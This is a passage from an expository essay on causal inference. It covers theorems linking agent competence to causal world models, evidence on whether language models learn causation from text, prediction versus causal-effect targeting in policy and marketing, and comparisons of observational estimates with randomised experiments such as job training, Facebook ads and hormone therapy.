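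A single decision can reveal relationships among variables that the agent never observes. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. To assess their risks without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects various diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI would need equally good causal knowledge to do the same.

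### Agents that pursue goals

Most agents do affect their surroundings. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended the theorem to cover them in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of competence, achieving many goals in one environment, in *General agents contain world models*. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and its rules never change, and that the agent sees the current state in full and can reach any state from any other.

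A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between sequences. A maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer. Suppose that for every goal with up to n sub-goals, an agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices then determine the probability P of each result of each action, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

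If an agent achieves goals with up to 101 sub-goals at least half as often as the best possible agent, it determines the probability of a result to within 0.1 when that probability is 1/2.

The proof again relies on either-or choices. In a simplified version, a robot will try a sticky door 100 times and must choose between two goals, opening it more than k times or at most k times. If the robot switches from the first goal to the second when k reaches about 30, the door must open on roughly 30% of attempts. In a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

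Myopic agents, which pursue only immediate results, are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect myopic agent's choices put no useful limits on any of the probabilities. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work next, and the best available action might work 1% or 99% of the time.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or see only part of the environment. But if every state looks the same to an agent, the best way to behave may not depend on the probabilities, and then nobody could recover them from its behaviour.

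A model of the effects of an agent's own actions is also less than a full causal model. Suppose an agent controls the hidden switch connected to the two lamps. It can achieve any goal involving the lamps by knowing that both light up when it flips the switch. It doesn't need to know whether the switch controls the second lamp directly or the first lamp triggers the second through a sensor. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changes to an environment requires strictly more causal knowledge than achieving new goals within it.

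### What the theorems leave out

Both theorems assume that a model has been shown to be competent. Most learned models have only been shown to be accurate on held-out data from the same source as their training data, which is much weaker evidence. The same was true of the model that forecast deaths from treatment status alone. If nobody has shown that a passive predictor stays accurate under interventions, neither theorem gives any reason to think it has learned causal structure.

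The theorems also don't show that training will produce the required competence. Richens and Everitt note that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, but the agent can't learn one that its training data don't identify. If the data contain only the joint distribution of diseases and symptoms, and there is no other information about which causes which, no algorithm can produce a model that is robust to changes in both. Their result is therefore consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, since a model can't become robust by training on records that leave the effect undetermined.

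Checking the premise is also difficult. To confirm that a forecaster has low regret when the hospital treats everyone, the hospital would have to treat everyone and count the deaths, which would answer the original question without the forecaster. Richens and colleagues make a related point about research on the inner workings of networks. They argue that assuming an agent behaves consistently under interventions more or less amounts to assuming it has a causal model, so using such behaviour to prove that it has one risks circularity.

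In practice, people would test a model on some interventions and trust it on others. The theorems don't guarantee that this trust is justified, because they require competence across the whole family of shifts. Richens and Everitt expect robustness to a smaller set of shifts to imply partial causal knowledge, which seems reasonable, but a user would still have to judge whether that knowledge includes the part that matters.

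The causal information is in the agent's decisions taken together. It doesn't follow that the agent plans with this information or could state it correctly.

Some passive predictors have learned more than surface patterns. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 study in which Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers edited it, the network's predictions changed to match the edited board, even for positions outside the training data. Game records are an especially favourable case, though, because they list every action and fixed rules determine what each one does.

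### The argument from text

Language models learn mostly from text. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that text contains interventional as well as observational data, including scientific articles about experiments and accounts of people changing a line of code to see whether a bug goes away. The results of an experiment are still interventional data for somebody who only reads about them.

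No number of ordinary records can distinguish the two lamp circuits. But one truthful sentence, "I switched on the first lamp by hand and the second stayed dark", would rule out the circuit with the sensor. The causal hierarchy theorem's negative result about observational data therefore doesn't apply to a model whose training text contains sentences like that.

Pearl was pessimistic about deep learning systems that make no reference to the world outside their data. Lampinen and colleagues reply that the explanations people write could supply that reference.

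Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) reported early evidence that language models had absorbed causal statements. They asked models which of two named variables, such as altitude and temperature, causes the other, and the models did well without seeing any measurements. In *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023) judged that the models of the time could answer causal questions from existing knowledge, like a combination of experts from many fields, but were not yet good enough to discover new causal knowledge or guide high-stakes decisions.

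### Learning how to experiment

Lampinen and colleagues asked whether a model could also learn how to discover causes from passive data. They trained a network to imitate an expert's recorded actions in simulated systems of five variables. In each system, the expert first intervened on every variable in turn, then used the results to raise a target variable as far as possible. The causal links differed from system to system, but variable D never affected variable E in the training records.

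In the hardest test, D was the best variable to change to raise E. The network ran the interventions, found the link and used it, and its reward was close to the maximum. Its choices matched the expert's much better than simple rules based on correlations did. It could do this only because it was free to intervene during the test, as observing the new system was not enough.

In another experiment, the correct object always stood out in shape, colour and texture at once, so the training records didn't show which feature mattered. Some networks also learned to predict written explanations that mentioned one of the features. In a later test, where different objects stood out in different ways, these networks chose by the feature their explanations had mentioned. They would presumably have done the same if the explanations had been false.

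Lampinen and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. They gave it four worked examples of a verbal version of the task, and in all four the relevant feature was one of the same two. The model could extend the strategy to the third feature only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

Language models can get better at choosing experiments with practice. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, gave a small language model the causal graph of a simulated system and trained it to choose interventions that would reveal how strong each link was. The training repeatedly compared the model's most and least useful proposals. In a system of five variables, the model's median total error was 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a standard Bayesian method with the same number of interventions.

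All this supports trusting a model that can run experiments, at least in small systems, but it doesn't support trusting one that has only the hospital's records.

### Parrots and witnesses

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) agree in *Causal Parrots* that text provides a "loop hole" in the causal hierarchy theorem, but they think a language model that uses it is only reciting.

Zečević and colleagues point out that training data can include facts about causes. Countries where people eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, presumably because richer countries have more of both. If many articles give this explanation, a model can learn from ordinary text prediction that eating more chocolate would not produce more laureates. It has learned a correlation between a causal question and the answer people usually give. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that this happens whenever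 a language model answers a causal question correctly, because the fact was in the training data and repeating it minimised the training error.

They concede that this would be extremely difficult to prove, because somebody would have to trace how the causal statements in the training data arose. Their experiments on models from GPT-3 to GPT-4 give it some indirect support. For instance, when they asked GPT-3 about the same variables in different words, its answers implied a noticeably different causal graph, which shouldn't happen if a system is using a stable causal model. However, the models are now several generations old, and GPT-4 already answered all their questions about abstract causal chains correctly. They suspect that some of those questions were in its training data.

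The conjecture is too strong as a claim about everything a passively trained model can do, because the imitation network inferred and used the link from D to E without any record of D affecting E. But recitation is a much more plausible explanation for a model's answer to a question like "does smoking cause cancer?"

It's not clear that recitation is a defect there. Almost everyone who knows that smoking causes cancer learned it from someone else, not by analysing the data. A doctor who prescribes a drug because of a published trial has good grounds for doing so without having run the trial. Zečević and colleagues accept part of this reply. By their definition, a model counts as causal with respect to a question if it gives the right answer about the intervention, wherever it got the answer. They also remark that people usually recall that it's colder at higher altitudes instead of consulting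 measurements.

Testimony is only as reliable as its source, though. A doctor can check whether a claim in a journal comes from a randomised trial. A language model's training text mixes trial reports with advertisements and observational studies whose authors mistook associations for effects. Unless the model cites something users can check, they can't tell which of these an answer came from. The chatbot whose training text praised most treatments was repeating testimony of little value.

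To learn a causal effect from text, a model also needs someone to have observed the effect and written about it. Nobody has written about the effect of a brand-new drug, or about how an established drug works on a particular hospital's patients. In these cases, the model has to reason from similar cases or from data that the user supplies.

### When correlations and experiments disagree

A user may supply both observational records and experimental results, and the two may point in opposite directions. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) studied how small transformers handle this conflict. The transformers had 25.7 million parameters and learned only from simulated worlds of 5 to 12 variables. In the test worlds, raising X raised Y, but a hidden confounder made X and Y move in opposite directions in the observational data.

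Xun trained separate models for three kinds of context. Each model received a few records from a world and had to predict Y after somebody set X to a given value. From predictions at five values of X, Xun calculated whether the model expected Y to rise, fall or stay roughly flat as X increased. The results for 50 worlds were:

| Records in the context | Correct direction | Flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
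| Observational only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observational and interventional | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventional only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

Sampling noise alone would lead even a perfect method to reverse the direction in about 9% of worlds, so the four reversals in the bottom row are unsurprising. The 29 in the top row are also unsurprising, since the correlation points the right way for most pairs of variables in these worlds. As the share of experimental questions in training rose from none to all, the models that saw only observational records predicted larger effects, but still in the wrong direction.

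The middle row is more worrying because the model got the direction wrong in 19 worlds even though the context included the results of experiments on X itself. Doubling the number of experimental records made no difference.

Xun then erased the observational records from this model's context, without retraining it. The model now got the direction right in seven of the nine worlds tested, and the average slope of its predictions was 56% of the true slope, up from −9% with the records in place. Nine worlds is a small sample, but a larger test gave a similar result. When Xun put one observational record alongside four experimental ones, the model was right in 31 of 37 worlds. With two observational records it was right in 22, and with four in 17. Replacing the numbers in the observational records with zeros raised the number of worlds it got right from 16 to 25 out of 33, so the extra length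 of the context was not the main problem.

Xun concludes that the model had learned to use experimental results and that the observational records suppressed this ability. If so, tests that contain only clean experimental evidence will overstate how well a model handles the mixture of evidence people usually have.

However, the scores are harder to interpret because X raised Y in every training and test world, so a model that always predicted an increase would have scored 50 out of 50. Xun checked for this with 50 worlds adapted from an existing benchmark. X lowered Y in 27 of them, and the model trained only on interventional contexts got the direction wrong in 24 of those 27, while the model trained on mixed contexts got it wrong in 25. Some of the improvement after the erasure may therefore have come from the models going back to predicting increases by default. That probably doesn't explain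 all of it, because in the worlds where X did raise Y, both models tended to predict larger increases when the true effect was larger.

Retraining on worlds with effects in both directions only partly solved the problem. With interventional contexts, the model learned to identify the direction of effects in worlds like those it had trained on, but it still tended to predict increases in the benchmark worlds. With mixed contexts, it learned almost nothing from the experiments.

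The models generalised to larger causal graphs. With interventional records only, the small model was right in 12 of the 16 larger worlds for which it gave a readable answer. Xun repeated the training with a larger network of 930 million parameters, but this did not help. The model with interventional contexts was right in only 14 of 50 worlds, mostly because it predicted almost no effect. The model with mixed contexts still reversed the direction far more often than the interventional one, in 14 of 44 worlds compared with 3 of 50.

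These networks had processed only simulated records. Unlike every large language model, they had never read a warning about confounding, so they are weak evidence about how a current chatbot would weigh a trial against a hospital's records. But the experiment suggests that someone with both trial data and observational records can easily check a model's answer by asking again without the observational records and seeing whether the answer changes direction.

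## The view that many decisions need a forecast and not a causal effect

The insurer in the hospital example needs only an accurate forecast, because setting money aside doesn't change how many patients die. A planner could likewise use stork counts to decide how many maternity beds a region needs. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) argues that many policy decisions also need only a forecast, and that economists have neglected them by concentrating on causal inference.

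They compare two people, one who faces a drought and must decide whether to invest in a rain dance, and another who sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella to work. The first needs to know whether rain dances cause rain, but the second only needs to know how likely rain is.

### Splitting the payoff

Let X₀ be the decision, Y the outcome and π(X₀, Y) the payoff. A change in the decision can alter the payoff directly, and it can also alter the outcome, which then alters the payoff. By the chain rule:

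dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀)

Kleinberg and colleagues call the first term prediction and the second causation. The prediction term is the value of the action with the outcome held fixed. The decision-maker knows the payoff function but needs a forecast of Y to evaluate it. The causation term contains ∂Y/∂X₀, the effect of the action on the outcome, so it is zero for an umbrella, which doesn't affect the rain. A rain dance is useful only if it brings rain, so its prediction term is zero.

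For a yes/no decision, write Y₁ for the outcome with the action and Y₀ for the outcome without it. Adding and subtracting π(1, Y₀) gives the same split:

π(1, Y₁) − π(0, Y₀) = [π(1, Y₀) − π(0, Y₀)] + [π(1, Y₁) − π(1, Y₀)]

Suppose carrying an umbrella is 1 unit of bother and getting wet is 10. If the chance of rain is p, the prediction term averages 10p − 1, so the umbrella is worth carrying when p is above 10%. A drug that doctors give only to prevent death is more like the rain dance, because apart from its price and side effects, its whole value comes from the causation term.

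A forecast matters more than a causal effect when people are responding to something they can't influence or that has already happened. Kleinberg and colleagues mention workers who need to know how long they will be unemployed to decide how much to save, and inspectors choosing which restaurants to visit.

These problems suit machine learning because the decision depends only on the forecast. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a regression that gives one variable a weight of 1 ± 0.001 and another a weight of 4 ± 10. An analyst who wants a good forecast should shrink the second weight, perhaps to zero, because it is mostly noise. Shrinking it biases the weight, which would matter to someone reading it as a causal effect.

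### Futile surgery

Their main example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. The operation costs about $15,000 and takes months of painful recovery, while the benefits accumulate over the rest of the patient's life. For a patient who dies within a year, the expense and pain therefore bring little benefit.

Kleinberg and colleagues studied 98,090 patients who had the surgery in 2010. They trained a model on two thirds of the patients and tested it on the rest. The model used 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims to predict death between one and twelve months after the operation. In that period, 4.2% of all patients died, compared with 24.2% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. Among the 1% with the highest predicted risk, the death rate was 43.5% according to the paper's table, but 56% according to its text.

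A simulation reassigned the operations of the riskiest tenth of patients to eligible people of average risk who had not had one. Across Medicare, this change would avert 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have survived the year, so the forecast alone does not settle whether to make the change.

The example also needs some causal assumptions. The researchers left out deaths in the first month because surgery can itself kill. They also had to assume that high-risk patients who survive don't benefit more than others. As indirect evidence, they found that visits to doctors for joint pain, physiotherapy and joint injections did not vary significantly with predicted risk. They trained the model on patients whom surgeons had accepted, but surgeons may have turned down some of the patients proposed as replacements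 for reasons that insurance claims don't record.

Antibiotic prescribing fits the umbrella pattern better. A prescription doesn't affect whether the infection was bacterial, so a doctor waiting for a test result needs a forecast of that result. *Complementarities between algorithmic and human decision-making* considers prescribing rules that treat the same number of bacterial infections with fewer antibiotics overall. Such a rule is an improvement however one weighs curing infections against limiting antibiotic use.

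### Forecasts that hide an intervention

Kleinberg and colleagues' list of prediction problems also includes identifying the young people at highest risk so that a programme can target them. This looks much less like deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because the programme is supposed to change what happens to those young people, and their risk without it doesn't show how much it would help.

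In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make a general case against predictive optimisation, which they define as using machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and make decisions about them based on those predictions. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and other items and identified several recurring flaws, including that good predictions may not lead to good decisions. They conclude that people should treat any predictive optimisation system as illegitimate unless its developer can justify how it avoids these flaws.

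This is a sensible burden of proof for systems that allocate help or punishment, but it doesn't settle which of them fail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) offers a more specific test. A forecast is enough if the decision-maker can work out how every possible decision would have turned out in each past case. Anyone who knows whether it rained can do this for the umbrella, but nobody can do it for a drug, because nobody saw how the untreated patients would have responded to it.

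American courts use the same risk scores for decisions that mainly need a forecast and for decisions that need a causal effect. Detaining a defendant before trial severely restricts the defendant's liberty, but it largely prevents new crimes outside jail, so the crime prevented is roughly the crime forecast. Courts also use the scores to assign supervised release, which ranges from electronic monitoring to counselling, and the evidence that it works is mixed. In data from Cook County, which includes Chicago, Liu and colleagues estimated that supervision reduced missed court dates somewhat more for riskier defendants. The estimated effect also differed considerably by race, so defendants with equal scores did not benefit equally.

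Risk was a worse guide in a programme for unemployed Americans. The programme scored people from 1 to 20 by how long they would probably claim benefits, and required those with high scores to attend employment services. Liu and colleagues describe a 2003 study of the programme by Black and others. The model in that study predicted the length of claims better than other states' models did, but the predicted length was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

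The forecast itself can also be wrong. Deciding who should get help requires estimating each person's risk without it, but the records usually include people who received some help. If courts have since introduced services that reduce rearrests, a model trained on older records will overestimate the risk. Koepke and Robinson, whom Liu and colleagues cite, call such forecasts "zombie predictions".

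### When the riskiest people benefit least

Suppose a phone company can afford to call 1,000 of its 3,000 customers to persuade them to stay. The numbers here are invented:

| Group of 1,000 | Leave without a call | Leave after a call | Departures prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 800 | 780 | 20 |
| Medium risk | 400 | 280 | 120 |
| Low risk | 100 | 130 | −30 |

Most of the high-risk customers have already chosen another company, but many in the medium-risk group are undecided. Calling the high-risk group would keep 20 customers, while calling the medium-risk group would keep 120. Calling everybody would keep only 110, because the call reminds some low-risk customers that their contract is about to end. The risk forecast in this example is perfect, so a more accurate model would not help.

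Ranking people by risk is correct if the action prevents the same fraction of bad outcomes at every level of risk. If a call kept a quarter of the would-be leavers in each group, it would prevent 200 departures in the high-risk group, 100 in the medium group and 25 in the low-risk group. Liu and colleagues give the example of a programme in Los Angeles that predicts who will become homeless and offers them a sizeable cash benefit. If the money is extremely effective for nearly everyone, a forecast is enough to decide who should get it.

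### Targeting by risk and by effect in the field

Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, tested the usual practice of sending retention offers to the customers most likely to leave. In one experiment, a North American membership organisation added a gift to some renewal letters. In the other, a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit. Ascarza used the random assignment to model how customers with different histories responded to the offer, then compared targeting by response with targeting by risk. According to the American Marketing Association, which gave the article an award, the departure rate was 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points lower with targeting by response. In some instances, targeting the riskiest customers increased departures.

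A more recent experiment had a similar result. *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025) describes a service provider that used to message every customer whose retention score was below 0.391. A randomised test showed that customers with very low scores responded badly to the messages, perhaps because they found them intrusive. A rule based on estimated effects selected only 6.47% of customers and increased retention by a relative 2.35% over the old rule.

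The evidence from student aid is more favourable to forecasting. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analyses two experiments at community colleges in New York, where students must renew their applications for federal aid every year. In 2017, half of 25,167 students were randomly assigned to receive extra reminders by text and email, and the share of them who filed by the deadline was 6.4 percentage points higher than the base of about 37%. In 2018, the difference was 12.1 points.

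The researchers asked what would have happened in 2017 if only half the students could have received reminders. Because reminders were assigned at random, they could answer this without a new experiment. To evaluate a targeting rule, they combined the results of reminded students the rule would have chosen with those of unreminded students it would have passed over. They tested each rule on students whose data they had not used to build it.

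| How to choose half the students | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| Least likely to file first | Less than a third |
| At random | Half |
| Largest effect first, estimated by a causal forest | 68% |
| Largest effect first, estimated from the forecast | About 75% |

Reminding the students who seemed to need help most raised filing from 36.5% to only about 38.5%, which is worse than choosing students at random. The causal forest, a method that searches directly for groups with different effects, raised it to 41.2%. Reminding the students forecast as most likely to file also did well, and it beat the causal forest when there were enough reminders for a large share of the students. Athey and colleagues suggest that a text message is a weak intervention, which works best on people who are already close to filing.

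### Why a good forecast can beat an effect estimate

The best rule in the table used the experiment to estimate only one number. Athey and colleagues first forecast each student's chance of filing without a reminder. They assumed that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of filing by the same factor, and estimated that factor from the experiment. If the factor were 1.5, a student with a 5% chance of filing would rise to 7.3%, one with a 50% chance to 60%, and one with a 95% chance to 96.6%. The reminders should therefore go first to students in the middle of the range.

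The causal forest makes no such assumption. It builds 3,000 divisions of the students, each made by repeatedly splitting them into groups with different estimated effects. It then estimates a reminder's effect on a student by comparing reminded and unreminded students who often land in the same group as that student. The drawback of this flexibility is that effects are hard to measure in small groups. For 200 similar students, about 40% of whom file, the standard error of the filing rate is about 3.5 points if none of them gets a reminder. If half of them do, the standard error of the difference between the halves is about 6.9 points, which is more than the average effect in 2017.

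The forest's estimates contained real information but exaggerated the differences between students. A predicted difference of 10 points corresponded to a real one of roughly 6 to 8. In simulations, the forest became the best method when Athey and colleagues made effects vary three times as much. With half as many students, it did worse relative to other methods when effects varied little.

An inaccurate estimate can also lead to the right decision. Suppose treatment is worthwhile if its effect is above 3 points. Estimating 30 when the true effect is 10 still leads to the right choice, whereas the much smaller error of estimating 4 when the true effect is 2 leads to the wrong one. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) points out that a model can therefore assign treatment well even if it estimates effects badly. The distinction should disappear with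 unlimited data, but the paper cites a case in which it persisted with more than half a billion observations.

In online advertising, a forecast of who will buy can separate people an ad influences from people it doesn't. Fernández-Loría and Provost found in *Causal Classification* (2022) that such forecasts performed very well in a real application. They concluded that some organisations might make good decisions about an intervention without any data on people who received it.

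That is an advantage, since a forecast needs only ordinary records. But someone has to know how to use the forecast. In the student experiment, an analyst with a good forecast could have given priority to the students most likely to file or to those least likely to, and Athey and colleagues say both policies were plausible beforehand. They learned which one worked from the experiment.

### Need, benefit and whether the action works

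Some organisations may want to help the people at highest risk even if others would benefit more. Liu and colleagues accept this as a moral reason for targeting by risk, for example when allocating scarce housing, but ask organisations to argue for it openly instead of presenting it as efficiency. In the programme for unemployed people, giving priority to those expected to be out of work longest might be fair to the worst off, while giving it to those who would gain most might free up places for others.

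Either policy makes sense only if the services help. Kleinberg and colleagues' argument also depends on knowing that an action helps, because it starts from a payoff function that the decision-maker already knows. People know that umbrellas keep off rain, antibiotics kill bacteria and a new hip relieves pain, but they didn't learn this from a forecast of rain, infection or death.

Introducing a forecast is also an intervention and has its own effects. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data*, note that a clinical model can rank patients well and estimate their risks accurately without improving their health. Doctors may not look at the prediction or may overrule it, and patients may not get the treatment their doctor intended. The same is true of models that estimate effects. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which randomly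 chosen caseworkers could see which employment programme would probably help each client most, but they largely ignored the recommendations.

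## Do estimates from observational data match experiments?

The hospital in the earlier examples can't tell from its own records whether doctors withhold treatment from frail patients. But if somebody has run a randomised trial of the same treatment, an analyst can compare the adjusted estimate from the records with the trial's result to see how much confounding the adjustment missed. Researchers have made such comparisons since the 1980s, for job training, advertising, drugs and software.

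### Job training

In the 1970s, the National Supported Work programme offered up to 12 months of training to Americans with very poor job prospects, such as former drug addicts and high-school dropouts. Its evaluators randomly assigned about half of the people they studied to a control group. In 1986, the economist Robert LaLonde replaced that control group with people from two national surveys, the Current Population Survey (CPS) and the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID). He wanted to know whether the statistical methods of the day could still recover the programme's effect.

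LaLonde's estimates from observational data mostly didn't match the experimental results. Imbens and Xu (2025), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, report that the experimental data gave a gain in 1978 earnings of about $886 for men and $851 for women, whichever method LaLonde used. With the survey groups as the comparison, the estimates varied widely, and many were large and negative. A model's fit to the data gave little indication of whether its estimate was right. Men in the surveys had earned about $14,000 (CPS) or $19,000 (PSID) on average in 1975, compared with $3,000 for men in the programme, so the regressions were extrapolating from people with steady jobs to people with hardly any work.

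Later researchers tackled this problem with propensity scores. A person's propensity score is the probability of receiving the treatment given the person's recorded traits. Analysts can use it to keep only the people in each group who have a counterpart in the other. Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba did this in 1999 for a subset of the men whose 1974 earnings were also recorded, and came close to the experimental result.

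Imbens and Xu reanalysed the same men with a range of modern estimators. Even the unadjusted difference between trainees and survey members changed enormously when they kept only comparable people:

| | CPS | PSID |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted difference, everyone | −$8,497 | −$15,204 |
| Unadjusted difference, comparable people only | $1,483 | −$1,505 |
| Experimental result, comparable people only | $1,911 | $306 |

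After this trimming, the choice of estimator hardly mattered. With the CPS group, the adjusted estimates all centred on the experimental result. With the PSID group, they were similar to one another but all negative. Only 80 trainees remained in that comparison, so the difference from the experimental result could be due to chance.

Imbens and Xu then ran a placebo test, which estimates an effect that must be zero. Training began after 1975, so it can't have changed earnings that year. Yet with both surveys, even after trimming, every method estimated that training had greatly reduced 1975 earnings. To run the test, Imbens and Xu had to leave 1975 earnings and employment out of the adjustment. The failure doesn't prove that the main estimates are wrong, since those two variables might be the confounders that matter. But an analyst without the experiment would have had little reason to believe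 the CPS estimate, even though it was about right.

The CPS result also looks like luck. When Imbens and Xu applied the same methods to LaLonde's original, larger group of men, most estimates were negative. Estimates for different kinds of trainees were poor even where the average was right. In the full CPS data, these estimates ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, compared with −$236 to $3,817 in the experiment. Imbens and Xu call the combination of Dehejia and Wahba's men with the CPS an outlier. Most methodological papers use this combination, and Imbens and Xu suspect it has given researchers false confidence.

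### Advertising on Facebook

More data does not guarantee that observational estimates will match experiments. LaLonde's surveys were small and recorded only a few traits per person. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2019) used far more data, from 15 American advertising experiments on Facebook with 500 million user observations. In each experiment, Facebook withheld a campaign's ads from a random group of users. The researchers set that group aside and compared users who saw the ads with users who could have seen them but didn't, adjusting for demographics and behaviour. The resulting estimates often differed greatly from the experimental results.

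People who spend more time online see more ads, and Facebook's system directs ads to the users it expects to respond. Both groups may be more likely to buy the product even without seeing the ad. The true effect of an ad is usually small, so even a modest difference in how likely people already were to buy can exceed it. If an ad raises purchases by 5%, but the people who see it were already 20% more likely to buy than others with the same recorded traits, most of the measured difference will be bias.

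Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) repeated the exercise in *Close Enough?* with 663 experiments, more than 5,000 recorded features per user and deep learning. They compared matching on propensity scores with double machine learning, which uses one model to predict who sees the ad and another to predict the outcome. The table shows the median lift, meaning the percentage by which the ads increased an outcome:

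| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Intermediate steps | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Machine learning removed much of the bias that matching left, but an advertiser who relied on it would still have greatly overestimated the campaigns' effects. Those 5,000 features were also more than most advertisers can get.

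### A new feature in Windows

A comparison at Microsoft had a more mixed result. In December 2022, the company switched on a new Windows feature for two weeks on a random 2.6% of the devices in an experiment. Other users could turn the feature on themselves, and in a second sample of 445,286 devices, 4.5% had done so. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) used the second sample to estimate the feature's effects and the experiment to check the estimates. The two samples contained nearly the same mix of devices and users, so the comparison was much fairer than LaLonde's.

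Their preferred method was a doubly robust estimator. It needs predictions μ₁(z) and μ₀(z) of the outcome with and without treatment for somebody with recorded traits z, and the propensity score e(z). The estimated effect is the average over everybody of

μ₁(z) − μ₀(z) + x(y − μ₁(z))/e(z) − (1 − x)(y − μ₀(z))/(1 − e(z))

where x is 1 for treated people and 0 for others, and y is the actual outcome. The first two terms are the predicted effect, and the others correct it using the prediction errors. Suppose a bad model predicted 20% mortality for treated severe patients at the hospital, where the true rate is 30%. Among the 400 who got the treatment, there would be 40 more deaths than predicted. Dividing by their propensity score of 0.8 turns this into 50 deaths, which is exactly what the model missed for all 500 severe patients. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the outcome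 predictions or the propensity scores are right. It still assumes that no hidden confounder exists.

Young and Dillon looked at two measures of device performance, one of which was a general measure that the feature was not designed to change. They dropped the 32% of devices with extreme propensity scores, nearly all of which had users who were very unlikely to opt in. They also tuned the prediction models carefully and averaged over many runs. After this, all five methods gave 95% intervals that contained the experimental result. With those devices included, only the doubly robust interval did.

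Tuning mattered about as much as the choice of method. The final estimate came closer to the experimental result when the preliminary models predicted held-out data better, and with the worst models it was no closer than the raw difference. A random forest with default settings produced an estimate of −55 on a measure that averages about 4, because it assigned very unstable weights to some devices. An analyst can avoid this problem without an experiment by testing how well a model predicts opting in.

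The other measure was a yes/no outcome that the feature was meant to change. In the experiment, the feature reduced the probability of this outcome by 43 percentage points, while the best observational estimate was a reduction of 54 points. Every method was off by a similar amount, and adjustment barely improved on the raw difference. Young and Dillon suspect that a confounder was missing. The recorded traits hardly predicted this outcome among devices with the feature, and the data had no measurements of either outcome from before the release.

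Part of the 11-point gap could also be real, because the feature may affect people who chose it and kept it differently from people who got it unasked. Volunteers could have turned the feature on months earlier, and the observational sample included only those who kept it on throughout the fortnight, while the experimental devices received it at the start.

Sensitivity analysis rated the inaccurate estimate, for the targeted outcome, as robust and the accurate one, for the general measure, as fragile. To reduce the estimated effect on the targeted outcome to zero, a hidden confounder would have to explain about 75% of the remaining variation in both the outcome and the treatment. For the general measure, 1.3% would be enough. The analysis tests whether confounding could account for the entire effect, which is unlikely when the effect is very large, even if the estimate is far off. Young and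 Dillon recommend also testing whether confounding could push the effect below the level that matters for the decision, such as the cost of the treatment.

The estimates from observational data were too large for every group of devices, but they put the groups in the correct order by size of effect on the targeted outcome. A company that can treat only some users might still choose the right ones.

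### Hormone therapy and heart disease

The best-known disagreement between observational studies and a trial concerns hormone therapy after menopause. In the Nurses' Health Study, researchers have followed a large group of American nurses with regular questionnaires since 1976. Grodstein, Manson and colleagues (2000) reported in *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease* that nurses currently taking hormones had a 39% lower risk of major coronary events than those who had never taken them, after adjustment for other cardiovascular risk factors. Other cohort studies had also linked hormone use to lower risk.

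The Women's Health Initiative then tested the idea by randomly assigning 16,608 women to oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, because the harms outweighed the benefits. The rate of coronary heart disease was 29% higher in the hormone group, about 7 extra cases a year for every 10,000 women.

Many people attribute the discrepancy to confounding, since women who took hormones tended to be richer and healthier. But the studies also differed in design. The trial followed women from the day they started treatment, whereas the cohort analysis compared women already taking hormones with women who never had, and so gave little weight to the period just after treatment began.

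Suppose hormones cause heart attacks mainly in susceptible women, and mainly in the first year. Of 1,000 women who start hormones, 18 have a heart attack in the first year and 8 in the second, compared with 10 in each year among 1,000 similar women who don't start. A two-year trial would count 26 heart attacks among the women who took hormones and 20 among those who didn't. A study that enrolled women who had already taken hormones for a year would count 8 against 10, so hormones would appear protective. Adjusting for wealth or diet would not correct this, because the women most at risk would have had their heart attacks before the study began.

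In *Observational Studies Analyzed Like Randomized Experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) reanalysed the nurses' data to imitate the trial. They treated each questionnaire as the start of a new trial and, among the women who would have been eligible at that point, compared those who then started hormones with those who didn't. They counted each woman in her original group even if she later stopped or started.

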